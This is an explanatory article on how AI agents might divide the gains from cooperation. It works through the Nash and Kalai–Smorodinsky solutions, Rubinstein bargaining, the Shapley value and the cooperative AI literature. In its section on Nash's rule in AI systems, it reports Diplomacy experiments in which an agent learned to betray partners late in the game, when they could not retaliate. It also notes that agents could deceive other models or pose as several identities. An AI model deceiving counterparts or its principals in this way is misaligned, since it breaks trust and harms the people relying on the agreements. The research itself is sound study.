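# Bargaining among AI agents: how agents should divide the gains from cooperation

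## The bargaining problem and why AI agents raise it anew

A bargaining problem arises when two or more parties can all gain from an agreement but disagree about which agreement to make. Economists and mathematicians have studied such problems since the mid-twentieth century, mostly with people, firms and governments in mind. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for someone with little supervision, now face these problems too, sometimes with another AI agent as the other party.

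Suppose a seller and a buyer each send an AI agent to negotiate the sale of an item. The seller and the buyer are the agents' principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf they bargain. The seller's agent will walk away from any price below 2 dollars, and the buyer's agent from any price above 14. Any price in between is better for both principals than no deal. At a price of p dollars, the seller gains p − 2 and the buyer gains 14 − p. These gains always add up to 12 dollars. This total is called the surplus, which is what the parties gain together from a deal compared with no deal. Changing the price only shifts dollars from one principal to the other.

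A general rule for choosing the price needs a common way to describe what each side stands to get. A utility function does this by giving each outcome a number that expresses how strongly a party prefers it. The simplest utility function assigns one unit per dollar gained, so a price of 5 dollars gives the seller 3 units and the buyer 9. But each extra dollar doesn't have to add the same utility. A seller who must raise 6 dollars by tonight cares much more about getting from 5 dollars to 6 than about getting from 9 to 10.

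The feasible set contains all the combinations of payoffs that the parties could reach by agreement. Here, with payoffs measured in dollars, it contains every pair of gains that adds up to 12 or less. It includes totals below 12 because the parties can waste some of the gains, for instance by haggling until the delay costs them both money. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs they get if they reach no agreement, here zero for each. It changes when one of them has an alternative deal. If another customer offers 5 dollars, the seller can gain 3 without this buyer, so the disagreement point becomes 3 for the seller and 0 for the buyer, and the surplus from dealing with this buyer shrinks from 12 dollars to 9.

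An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other outcome makes one party better off and none worse off. Every price from 2 to 14 dollars passes that test, provided the parties waste nothing on the way:

| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total | Pareto-efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at 3 dollars | 1 | 11 | 12 | Yes |
| Sale at 8 dollars | 6 | 6 | 12 | Yes |
| Sale at 13 dollars | 11 | 1 | 12 | Yes |
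| Sale at 8 dollars, after a delay that costs each side 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | No |
| No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The table adds the seller's gain to the buyer's, which assumes transferable utility, meaning that all parties value a common currency equally and can pay each other in it. This assumption affects which agreements are Pareto-efficient. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two possible agreements, one worth 15 to party A and 10 to party B, the other worth 1 to A and 11 to B. If the parties cannot pay each other, both agreements are Pareto-efficient, because A does better under the first and B does better under the second. If A can pay B, the second agreement is no longer efficient, because the parties can choose the first and have A pay 2 to B, which leaves A with 13 and B with 12. Under transferable utility,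 then, the parties can choose the agreement with the largest total and settle the shares by payment afterwards.

### Whether the surplus is realised, and who gets it

A rule for dividing the surplus has to be judged on both efficiency (whether the parties realise the whole 12 dollars) and fairness (how they share it). A sale at 13.99 dollars is fully efficient but leaves the buyer only a cent. If there is no sale, the two sides are treated equally, but neither gains anything. Every price from 2 to 14 dollars is efficient, so choosing among them requires another criterion. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome given a feasible set and a disagreement point. The best known, published by John Nash in 1950, sets the price of this sale at 8 dollars.

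Efficiency and fairness are separate ideas, but in practice the struggle over shares is one of the main reasons surplus is wasted. Suppose the buyer's limit is a private value, meaning that the seller's agent does not know how much the deal is worth to the buyer. The seller's agent thinks limits of 14 dollars and 6 dollars are equally likely. If it asks for 14 dollars, it sells half the time and gains 12, an average of 6. If it asks for 6 dollars, it always sells but gains only 4. It therefore does better on average by asking for 14, but half the time it loses a sale that would have produced 4 dollars of surplus. The buyer's agent cannot fix this by announcing a limit of 6, because an agent with a limit of 14 would announce the same.

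Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trace many bargaining failures to this trade-off between demanding more and risking refusal. They cite Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem that a buyer and a seller with private values cannot in general be sure of trading whenever trade would benefit both. They infer that greater AI capability may not help by default, because the failure comes from the parties' incentives rather than a lack of ability. In the example, a more capable agent for the seller would still ask for 14 dollars if it had the same information.

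This waste could be avoided if a buyer's agent with a limit of 6 dollars could prove it. The seller's agent would then ask that buyer for 6 dollars and ask anyone without such proof for 14. Every worthwhile sale would go through, but the seller would get practically all of the surplus.

### The research programme on cooperative AI

Much of the work that applies these ideas to AI agents is called cooperative AI. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, proposed it in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* as a field for AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They argued that their colleagues had put too much effort into games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so there is no surplus to divide. By their count, 10 to 15 percent of machine-learning papers' citations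 of multi-agent research were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 percent for economics papers. These figures are rough because they sorted the papers by keyword.

Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish "vertical" from "horizontal" coordination. Vertical coordination concerns whether a machine does what its one principal intends. It resembles the principal–agent problem in economics, which Baumann's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats as a special case of designing incentives. Horizontal coordination concerns several principals whose wishes all count. The 12-dollar sale is a horizontal problem, and it remains one even if both agents serve their principals perfectly. Dafoe and colleagues argue that research on aligning AI with its users gives relatively little attention to bargaining, trust and commitment because it focuses on vertical coordination.

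They group the skills needed for cooperation into four categories, each of which has a counterpart in the sale. An agent needs understanding, for instance to estimate the other side's limit, and communication that the other side has reason to believe. It may need commitment, so that neither party backs out after agreeing. It may also need institutions, a term they use broadly to include conventions, legal systems and negotiation platforms. They place bargaining under institutions and list several open tasks: designing formal protocols for making offers, finding algorithms that run in a reasonable time, and supporting the exchange in ways that lead to high total welfare. They warn that people may abandon a cooperative arrangement if they think it divides the rewards unfairly. They also ask whether the axioms behind theorists' rules for collective choice still suit groups of people and machines.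 They would prefer an early answer, because conventions and protocols are hard to change once many systems depend on them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works to reduce risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, approached bargaining through concerns about war and extortion. Its research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), deals with AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In Clifton's view, the losses from failed bargains may grow enormously with the power of the parties, so a kind of failure that costs a few dollars in a shop could be catastrophic between systems that control weapons or infrastructure.

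The agenda borrows a puzzle from political science. Why do rational states fight when a settlement could give each what it expects from fighting and spare both the losses of war? In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon offered three explanations: the parties cannot bind themselves to a settlement, they have private information they have reason to misrepresent, or they are fighting over something they cannot divide. Clifton uses an example from Robert Powell to show why indivisibility is the weakest of these. Suppose a territory is worth 100 to each of two countries, the stronger has a 60 percent chance of winning it, and war would cause each side losses worth 20. Fighting then has an expected value of 40 to the stronger country and 20 to the weaker. If both trust a simulator of the war, they can run it once to decide who gets the territory, which raises those values to 60 and 40 without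 dividing the territory. The example depends on that shared trust, since two countries that disagree about the odds would have to bargain over the simulator.

Agents' agreement on a rule for dividing the gains matters as much as the rule itself. In the agenda's chapter on peaceful bargaining, which the Effective Altruism Foundation published in an online series, two agents want the same prize, and each can bind itself to carry out a threat unless the other gives the prize up. If both do so, both threats are carried out. A more careful agent would bind itself to act only if the other refused a particular split. Both agents would prefer many different splits to the risk of disaster, so each needs a bargaining solution to choose one. If they use the same solution, neither threat is carried out, but if they use different solutions or estimate the payoffs slightly differently, their demands clash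 and the scheme fails. Partly for this reason, the organisation has since looked for methods that require less agreement, the subject of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*.

In 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation brought much of this work together in its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Its 44 authors include Clifton and several of Dafoe's co-authors. Hammond and colleagues divide failures among AI agents into miscoordination (the agents want the same thing and still fail), conflict and collusion. They define conflict as any outcome short of Pareto efficiency among parties with partly different aims, so a failed 12-dollar sale is a small conflict. They list bargaining solutions among the possible remedies because these can single out one outcome when several would do, although they concede that the idea of a single right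 outcome is contentious. They also warn that a remedy probably won't help when self-interested companies develop the agents independently if it requires every agent to learn in the same way or someone to rewrite the agents' objectives.

### How AI agents differ from human bargainers

Many of the rules for dividing a surplus date from the 1950s, and their inventors did not have software in mind. The programme's authors point to several differences that give reason to examine those rules again:

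- Agents may be able to make commitments that others can verify. A counterpart could read a program's code instead of taking its word, but Hammond and colleagues call the power to commit dual-use, since it serves threats as well as promises, and in 2025 they judged that code-reading had yet to find practical applications.
- Owners can copy an agent cheaply, or split one into several. Suppose that three agents, all of them necessary to a project, share 12 dollars equally; if one owner enters two agents in place of one, the shares fall from 4 dollars to 3 and that owner collects 6.
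- Different developers build the agents separately. Stastny and colleagues describe companies that train their negotiators apart, so that two incompatible ideas of a reasonable split may meet for the first time in a live deal.
- Agents deal at great speed and scale. Hammond and colleagues recall the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about 1 trillion dollars in 15 minutes and trading algorithms made the fall worse, though later studies found that they had not started it.
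- Agents differ in skill, and so a principal's share may depend on which agent the principal can afford. Hammond and colleagues list "agentic inequality" among the ethical problems of the field, and note that a gap in model size or training data may make it easier for one model to deceive another.

AI agents may also lack some of the instincts that protect people when they bargain. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Standard theory predicts that the proposer will offer very little and the other player will accept. But people typically refuse splits they find unfair, even though they lose money by refusing, so a proposer who expects a refusal has reason to offer more. The Effective Altruism Foundation series raises the possibility that AI systems will pick up similar habits if their training involves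 other agents, but notes that they have no evolved signals, such as visible anger, to show that they mean what they say. An agent that doesn't refuse unfair splits is easy to exploit. If the buyer's agent knows that the seller's agent will take anything above $2, it can offer $2.01.

There are six main answers to the question of how such agents should divide what they gain:

- They can split by principles agreed in advance, as under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.
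- They can split by contribution, as under the Shapley value, which pays each member of a team for what it adds.
- They can split by bargaining strength, as under the CoCo value.
- They can adopt the ROSE value, a rule designed to give threats little reward.
- They can make commitments that need no shared idea of fairness, known as safe Pareto improvements, which change how the parties bargain and leave all of them at least as well off.
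- Their principals can leave the split to the rules of a marketplace.

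## Splitting by agreed principles: the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

The axiomatic approach to bargaining starts with conditions, called axioms, that a rule for splitting gains must satisfy in every bargaining problem. If only one rule satisfies a short list of axioms, anyone who accepts the list must also accept that rule's splits, including those that turn out badly for them. Two developers who would never agree on who deserves the better price in a particular sale might still agree that the units in which their agents report utility shouldn't affect the outcome. They can settle such points before their agents negotiate any deals, when neither developer knows which side a rule will favour, and then build the resulting rule into their agents.

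Nash (1950) derived the first rule of this kind in *The Bargaining Problem*. He assumed two highly rational, equally skilled bargainers who each know fully what the other wants.

Suppose agents A and B must divide some computing time. A gets a share x and B gets the rest, 1 − x. A's utility is x. B has diminishing returns, with utility √(1 − x), so a quarter of the time gives B half as much utility as all of it. If they reach no deal, both get utility 0.

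These utilities describe how the agents choose between gambles. B is indifferent between getting a quarter of the time for certain and a coin toss for all or nothing, while A would need at least half the time for certain to give up the same coin toss. Nash took this way of measuring utility from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It fixes the shape of each agent's utility function but not its units, because B would make the same choices if all its utilities were doubled.

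Five axioms matter most in what follows:

- Pareto efficiency: the rule always picks a Pareto-efficient outcome.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same after the parties swap places, both get the same payoff.
- Scale invariance: if one party multiplies its utilities by a positive number or adds a constant to them, the rule still picks the same division of the computing time.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the rule picks some outcome and other options then disappear, it still picks that outcome, provided the disagreement point hasn't changed.
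- Monotonicity: suppose new options let B get at least as much as before at every payoff A might receive, while A's best possible payoff stays the same. Then B must not end up with less.

The first three are hard to reject. If a rule left some computing time unused, the agents could bargain again over the remainder. Symmetry follows if the rule may use only the payoffs, because the payoffs in a symmetric problem favour neither side. Nash understood symmetry as equal bargaining skill, so his rule doesn't give a more skilful agent a larger share. Scale invariance follows from how he measured utility.

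No rule can satisfy all five axioms. Only Nash's rule satisfies the first three and independence of irrelevant alternatives. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) showed that replacing independence with monotonicity also leaves a single rule, which differs from Nash's.

### Four rules and one example

Let a and b be the payoffs of A and B, and let a₀ and b₀ be their payoffs without a deal. Let m be the most A could get from any deal that leaves B no worse off than no deal, and n the most B could get on the same terms. Four rules then compete:

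- The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains, (a − a₀)(b − b₀).
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution picks the efficient outcome at which (a − a₀)/(m − a₀) = (b − b₀)/(n − b₀). Each party gets the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain.
- The egalitarian solution picks the efficient outcome at which the gains are equal, a − a₀ = b − b₀. It belongs to a family of rules with fixed ratios between the gains, from Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*.
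- The utilitarian solution maximises the total, a + b.

In the computing-time problem, Nash's rule maximises x√(1 − x). At the maximum, a slightly larger share for A would raise A's payoff by the same percentage as it lowers B's. That gives 1/x = 1/(2(1 − x)), so x = 2/3. Each agent could get at most 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule equates their payoffs, x and √(1 − x), which gives x ≈ 0.618. The egalitarian rule gives the same split here because the two best payoffs are equal. The utilitarian rule maximises x + √(1 − x), which gives x = 3/4.

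The rules behave differently when the problem changes. This table shows A's share in the original problem and in two variations on it:

| Rule | Original problem | B's utilities doubled | Shares above 0.7 ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.497 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.828 | 0.618 |
| Utilitarian | 0.750 | 0 | 0.700 |

### Whether units should matter

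Doubling B's utilities doesn't change what B wants. The Nash product doubles at every x, so the same x still maximizes it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule compares each agent's gain as a fraction of its maximum possible gain, and these fractions don't change either. The splits under the other two rules change a lot, in opposite directions. Under the egalitarian rule, B now appears to gain twice as much from any given share, so it needs less computing time to match A's gain and loses more than half of the time it had. The utilitarian rule gives B all the computing time, because B now appears to get much more utility from it.

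This is a serious flaw if the units are arbitrary, but not if the parties share a meaningful unit. If both principals measure the value of computing time in dollars, then doubling B's figures means that the time is worth twice as much to B, and a sensible rule might well respond to that. In the 12-dollar sale from the previous section, the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules give the same price as Nash's, 8 dollars, while the utilitarian rule ranks all the prices equally.

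Nash gave an example that shows what a common currency adds. Bill and Jack can barter small goods, among them a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. Under Nash's rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a bat and the ball in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. Bill gives up the ball, even though he values it more than Jack does, because he has no better way to compensate Jack. If they also had money and valued it equally, Bill could keep the ball and pay Jack 5, which would leave each with a gain of 9.

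Scale invariance also has a drawback. A rule that ignores units can't give a party more because it needs more, and may even give it less. B gets only a third of the computing time under Nash's rule because the first small portion matters so much to it that it would rather take a modest share for certain than risk getting nothing. If B's utility were proportional to its time, as A's is, the two would split the time equally. B could therefore gain by pretending that its utility is proportional. Scale invariance doesn't prevent this kind of misreporting, which marketplace rules have to deal with.

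### Why Nash's axioms force the product

It isn't obvious why four mild-looking conditions should require maximizing the product of the agents' gains. Nash's proof is short, and the computing-time problem illustrates it.

The product of the payoffs is largest at x = 2/3, where A's payoff is 0.667 and B's is 0.577. Because of scale invariance, we can choose new units in which each of these payoffs equals 1. The outcome with the largest product is then the point (1, 1), where the product is 1.

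In these units, no feasible pair of payoffs adds up to more than 2. If one did, the agents could agree to a lottery that usually gives them (1, 1) and occasionally gives them that pair. With a small enough chance of that pair, the product of their expected payoffs would be above 1, which is impossible because (1, 1) has the largest product of any feasible pair.

We can enlarge the problem by replacing its feasible set with a big square that has one side on this line and contains every original option. The square is symmetric between the parties, so efficiency and symmetry leave (1, 1) as the only possible answer. When we remove the extra options to return to the original problem, (1, 1) is still available, so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to keep it. Converting back to the old units gives x = 2/3.

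The proof relies most on the last axiom, independence, which extends the answer from an easy symmetric problem to a lopsided one. Together with scale invariance, it even makes the efficiency axiom almost unnecessary. Suppose a rule wasted half the possible gains by picking a point halfway between no deal and some efficient outcome. Now suppose we halve both agents' utilities. Every payoff pair in the halved problem was also feasible in the original one, and the point the rule picked is still available, so by independence the rule must pick it again. But by scale invariance, the payoffs at the chosen point should have halved. Both can be true only if the payoffs were zero to begin with. A rule that satisfies these two axioms and gives both parties some gain can't waste anything.

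### Options that nobody would choose

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed of Nash's axioms. Suppose a safety policy caps A's share at 0.7 in the case shown in the table's last column. Nash's rule still gives A 0.667, since that is within the cap. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, A's share drops from 0.618 to about 0.50, because the most A could get has fallen from 1 to 0.7 while B could still get everything.

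Nash defended his axiom by imagining that the parties agree in steps. If both would accept 0.667 as fair with every option available, they should also be willing to make a weaker agreement first that rules out only shares above 0.7. They then face the smaller problem, so they should still settle on 0.667.

The objection is that unused options can still be useful in a negotiation. A could have opened by asking for 0.9 and then dropped the demand in return for a concession from B. The cap takes this tactic away from A without limiting B, so it would be odd if it never changed the result.

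But because the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule responds to unused options, an agent whose counterpart follows it has a reason to seek out extreme options just to have them on the list. With the cap in place, the rule gives A a share of about half the time. If A can get the cap lifted, its share rises to 0.618, although neither agent expects A to receive more than 0.7 in either case.

Nash's rule has a different weakness. It violates the monotonicity axiom, so an agent can end up worse off when its options improve. Suppose the deal now includes an old machine that only B can use. B's payoff at each x becomes 1 − x/2 instead of √(1 − x), which is at least as high as before for every x, and A's options are unchanged. Nash's rule now maximises x(1 − x/2), which gives A all the computing time and leaves B with the old machine. B's payoff falls from 0.577 to 0.5, so B would therefore do better to hide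 or destroy the machine. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, A gets two thirds of the time and B's payoff rises from 0.618 to 0.667.

*Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2020) discusses exactly this kind of problem. Ann and Bob must divide a peanut butter cake and a chocolate cake. Ann likes both equally, but Bob is allergic to peanuts. Nash's rule gives Ann the peanut butter cake and Bob the chocolate one. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Ann a third of the chocolate cake as well, and a rule that Micha Perles and Michael Maschler published in 1981 gives her half of it.

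Each answer has a reasonable argument behind it. Ann can argue that Bob can't eat the peanut butter cake, so they have only the chocolate cake to share and should halve it. Bob can reply that they would each get one cake if he had no allergy, and since Ann doesn't mind which one she gets, she should take the peanut butter. Bob's argument is essentially Nash's step from a symmetric problem to a lopsided one.

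Gul and Pesendorfer conclude that several outcomes can count as equitable. Their solution returns a set of outcomes instead of a single one, and for two parties the set includes all three of these divisions. The widely shared axioms don't seem to narrow the choice any further, so two agents that have to settle on one division would need an additional convention. The case for either independence or monotonicity isn't strong enough to assume that every developer would choose the same one.

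### How self-interested agents might arrive at Nash's split

An agent that cares only about its own principal has no reason to follow an axiom for its own sake. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed how such agents would negotiate offer by offer. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. The other player either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes the next proposal. There is no deadline, but each round of delay multiplies the value of player 1's share by d₁ and player 2's by d₂, both below 1.

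A proposer needs to offer only as much as the other player would get by refusing and making its own proposal a round later. The same is true of that later proposal, and these two conditions determine a single pair of offers. The first proposer asks for (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂) of the pie, and the other accepts immediately. This is the only perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that neither player could improve on at any stage. If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer in the 12-dollar sale gets 6.32 dollars and the other side gets 5.68. At 0.99, the amounts are 6.03 and 5.97, so the advantage of going first almost disappears.

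*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that the equilibrium of this game approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small. This holds whether the pressure comes from impatience or from the risk that negotiations break down.

The computing-time problem shows this convergence. Suppose each refusal carries a 10 percent risk that the deal collapses for good. When A proposes, it asks for 0.701 of the time, and when B proposes, it offers A 0.631. A is indifferent between accepting 0.631 and refusing it for a 90 percent chance of 0.701, and B is likewise indifferent between accepting A's proposal and refusing it. If the risk falls to 1 percent, the two proposals give A 0.670 and 0.663, which are closer to the 2/3 it gets in Nash's split. The agents approach that split by working out what the other would accept,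 without any concern for fairness.

This is probably the best answer to the complaint that Nash's axioms are a matter of taste. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) notes that Nash saw the two methods as complementary. But the bargaining game also shows how much the split can depend on differences in patience, which the symmetry axiom leaves out. Suppose that each round of delay reduces A's payoff by 1 percent and B's by 2 percent. If A proposes first, A's share of the time is now about 0.80. If the percentages are swapped, so that A is the less patient agent, its share is about 0.50. The split depends on the ratio of these losses, even though both are tiny. When B loses twice as much as A, the game approaches the outcome that maximises a²b instead of ab, as if the more patient agent's gain counted twice.

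The form of the cost matters even more. Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed amount for each round instead of losing a percentage. If the first proposer has the lower cost, it gets the whole pie. If it has the higher cost, it gets only an amount equal to the other player's cost for one round. This model would apply to an AI agent whose principal pays a flat fee per message. If a message costs the seller's side 1 cent and the buyer's side 2 cents, then in theory the seller gets all 12 dollars when it moves first.

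Real bargainers are unlikely to go that far. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all significantly affected the result. The model fit the data well only with an added bias toward refusing unequal offers. The theory also assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs and costs of delay. If they don't, they may not reach the immediate agreement it predicts. The seller's agent in the previous section, for example, didn't know the buyer's limit.

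### Nash's rule in AI systems

Researchers have built Nash's rule into AI agents to choose among deals. An early and unusually complete example is *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles et al., 2022), which added negotiation to agents that already played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players negotiate before each turn and then move simultaneously, and one player's units can support another's. The original agents had learned from records of human games and then by reinforcement learning, but they couldn't communicate.

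Kramár and colleagues tried two protocols. Under the first, which did not use Nash's rule, two agents could agree only on peace for the next turn, and each proposed it if its simulations predicted a higher chance of winning with the agreement than without it. Under the second, each agent could propose one contract to each of the other players, specifying exactly what both would do next turn. Each agent then chose one of the contracts that involved it, and a deal took effect only if both sides chose the same one.

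Under the second protocol, an agent had to find contracts that the other side would accept. It sampled possible moves for both sides, estimated how each combination would affect both players' chances of winning, and ranked the contracts by the product of the two gains. Suppose one contract raises the players' chances by 4 and 2 percentage points and another raises both by 3. Both contracts add 6 points in total, but the products are 8 and 9, so the second ranks higher. Kramár and colleagues chose Nash's rule partly because it favors balanced contracts, and the other side would probably refuse a one-sided one. The agent had to sample because a player can have more than 10²¹ legal combinations of moves in a single turn.

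They also had to decide what "no deal" meant, because a player who turns down one contract may sign another with a different player. The agents simulated the deals that everyone else might make and repeatedly updated the disagreement point, which can change the split a lot. If A in the computing-time problem had an alternative worth 0.3, its share under Nash's rule would rise from 0.667 to 0.767. A could also gain by reducing what B would get without a deal, which is why the CoCo value takes threats into account.

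Agents that negotiated under the second protocol won up to 2.49 times as often as those that couldn't communicate. With peace agreements alone, they won up to 56 percent more often. Each comparison covered 10,000 games. These results show that making deals is valuable, but not that Nash's rule is better than the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule or any other, because the opponents made no deals. Comparing the two protocols doesn't show this either, because their contracts also differed. All the negotiators used the same trained networks to estimate their chances, so they had none of the disagreements over payoffs that separately built agents might have.

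These results also assumed that agreements were binding. When Kramár and colleagues dropped this assumption, agents that broke contracts whenever it seemed profitable won two to three times as often as agents that kept them. Some agents retaliated against a broken contract by working to reduce the offender's chances for the rest of the game. When most players did this, frequent contract-breakers won less often than the other players.

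The researchers then tuned a contract-breaking agent to play against six such agents. It learned to honour at least 99.7 percent of its contracts and to betray its partners only late in the game, when they could do little to retaliate. It still won 1.0 to 1.7 percent more often than they did. So a good rule for choosing a deal isn't enough by itself, and even with a strong deterrent, betrayal still gave a small advantage.

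More recent work tries to get a generative model to produce Nash's solution directly. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, begin by observing that a model trained on human negotiations will copy human mistakes. People often accept an early offer and miss deals that would be better for both sides.

Their system is a diffusion model, which begins with random noise and turns it into an answer over a series of small corrections. Here the answer is a pair of payoffs. The model first learns from past outcomes. In the last part of the process, an extra term pushes each estimate toward a higher Nash product and away from any payoff below a party's disagreement point. Singh and colleagues measured success by the average Nash product as a percentage of the best possible:

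| Data | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 artificial problems | 24.3% | 99.5% |
| People dividing camping supplies | 5.6% | 54.2% |
| People dividing books, hats and balls | 67.5% | 88.7% |

With guidance, no party ever got less than its disagreement payoff. The timing of the guidance made a large difference. Guidance from the first step reached only 59.3 percent on the artificial problems, and a single correction after the model had finished raised the camping result to only 5.9 percent.

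The figures for the artificial problems are convincing within their limits, but those for the human data are harder to interpret. The system has to know both disagreement points and both sides' priorities, which real negotiators often conceal. It also assumes that the efficient outcomes lie on a quarter circle of radius 1, whatever goods are at stake. In both human datasets, the guided model's scores imply a best possible product of 0.5, which is the maximum on such a circle when both disagreement payoffs are zero. This suggests that the scores were measured against the assumed curve rather than the best division of the actual supplies. Singh and colleagues also chose their settings by performance on the test data, so the reported scores probably overstate how well the method works. In the computing-time problem, where the efficient outcomes follow a different curve, a point on the quarter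 circle could represent more than any real division would give the two agents.

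## Splitting by contribution: the Shapley value in teams of agents

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, can earn 90 dollars by working together. As pairs, A and B can earn 60, A and C can earn 30, and B and C can earn nothing. No agent can earn anything alone. Nash's rule, extended to three parties, would give each agent 30 dollars, because it compares the full deal only with no deal. A could fairly object that B and C earn nothing without it.

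Another view is that each agent should get what it adds, but these amounts can come to more than there is to share. If C leaves, the total falls from 90 dollars to 60, so C adds 30. By the same test, B adds 60 and A adds 90, which makes 180 dollars, twice the total. The test counts some dollars twice. For instance, A and B need each other to earn their 60, and both get credit for all of it.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way around this. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time and that each receives whatever the total rises by when it joins. The Shapley value is an agent's average receipt over all possible orders:

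| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 45 | 30 | 15 |

To write this as a formula, let v(S) be what a coalition S, a group of agents who act together, can earn. In a team of n agents, agent i gets

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

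where the sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. B adds 60 to A alone (one order in six) and 60 to A and C together (two orders in six), which gives 10 + 20 = 30.

Like Nash's rule, the Shapley value is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms:

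- Efficiency: the shares add up to everything the full team earns.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the earnings come from two separate projects, an agent's share is the sum of its shares in each.

In the example, the 90 dollars could come from a 60-dollar project that needs A and B and a 30-dollar project that needs A and C. C is a null player in the first, so A and B get 30 dollars each. B is a null player in the second, so A and C get 15 each. Adding these up gives A 45, B 30 and C 15. Additivity is the axiom most open to dispute, because it rules out giving A less from one project on the grounds that A already does well from the other.

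Self-interested agents may end up near these shares without accepting any axioms. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) trained agents to form teams and agree on how to share a fixed reward. Each agent had a weight, and a team succeeded if its combined weight passed a threshold, like parties forming a majority in parliament. If two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2, any two of them have a majority, so the Shapley value gives each a third of the power. The trained agents' average rewards came close to the Shapley values, although nobody had built the rule into them. However, their agreements were binding, and every team won either the whole reward or nothing.

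### When one agent enters as several

Suppose C's work has two steps, and C's owner assigns them to two agents, C1 and C2. The 30-dollar project now has three necessary members instead of two. Each gets 10 dollars, so the owner collects 20 instead of 15 for the same work. The extra 5 dollars comes from A, whose total share falls from 45 to 40.

A and B can respond in the same way. Once all three owners have split their agents in two, the shares are back at 45, 30 and 15, but the team has six members.

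Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give a general formula for the gain. If a project needs n parties and one of them splits into k identities, all of them necessary, that party's share grows by a factor of nk/(n + k − 1). For C, with n = 2 and k = 2, the factor is 4/3. Each further identity adds less. C's second is worth 5 dollars, its third 2.50 and its fourth 1.50, so a fee of 2 dollars per extra identity would stop C at three.

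*Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) proved that other rules share this weakness, because no rule can pay out everything, treat symmetric agents equally and remove the incentive to use false names. The first two requirements mean that two agents that need each other must get half each, and three that all need each other must get a third each. One of the two agents can therefore raise its share from 1/2 to 2/3 by posing as two.

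Splitting can also backfire. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) describes a player whose share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if it splits in two but falls to 1/6 if it splits in five. When agents are substitutes, they may do better by merging. In one of Yokoo and colleagues' examples, a job needs skill a together with either b or c, and three agents have one skill each. The agent with skill a gets 2/3 and the other two get 1/6 each, but those two can raise their combined share from 1/3 to 1/2 by posing as one agent.

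Yokoo and colleagues considered paying for skills instead of agents. If C's two steps count as separate skills, C gets 20 dollars whether it enters as one agent or two. C would get only 15 dollars if they counted as one skill, so its owner has a reason to argue for counting them separately.

Agents can also hide skills. In the job above, an agent with both b and c gets 1/3 if it declares both but 1/2 if it declares only b, because b then looks indispensable. To prevent this, Yokoo and colleagues used the core, the set of divisions under which no group could get more by leaving. Their "anonymity-proof core" uses only such divisions and ensures that no agent gains by hiding a skill. In this job it gives everything to the agent with skill a. In some problems no rule does both. A weaker version always exists, but under it some groups may gain by leaving.

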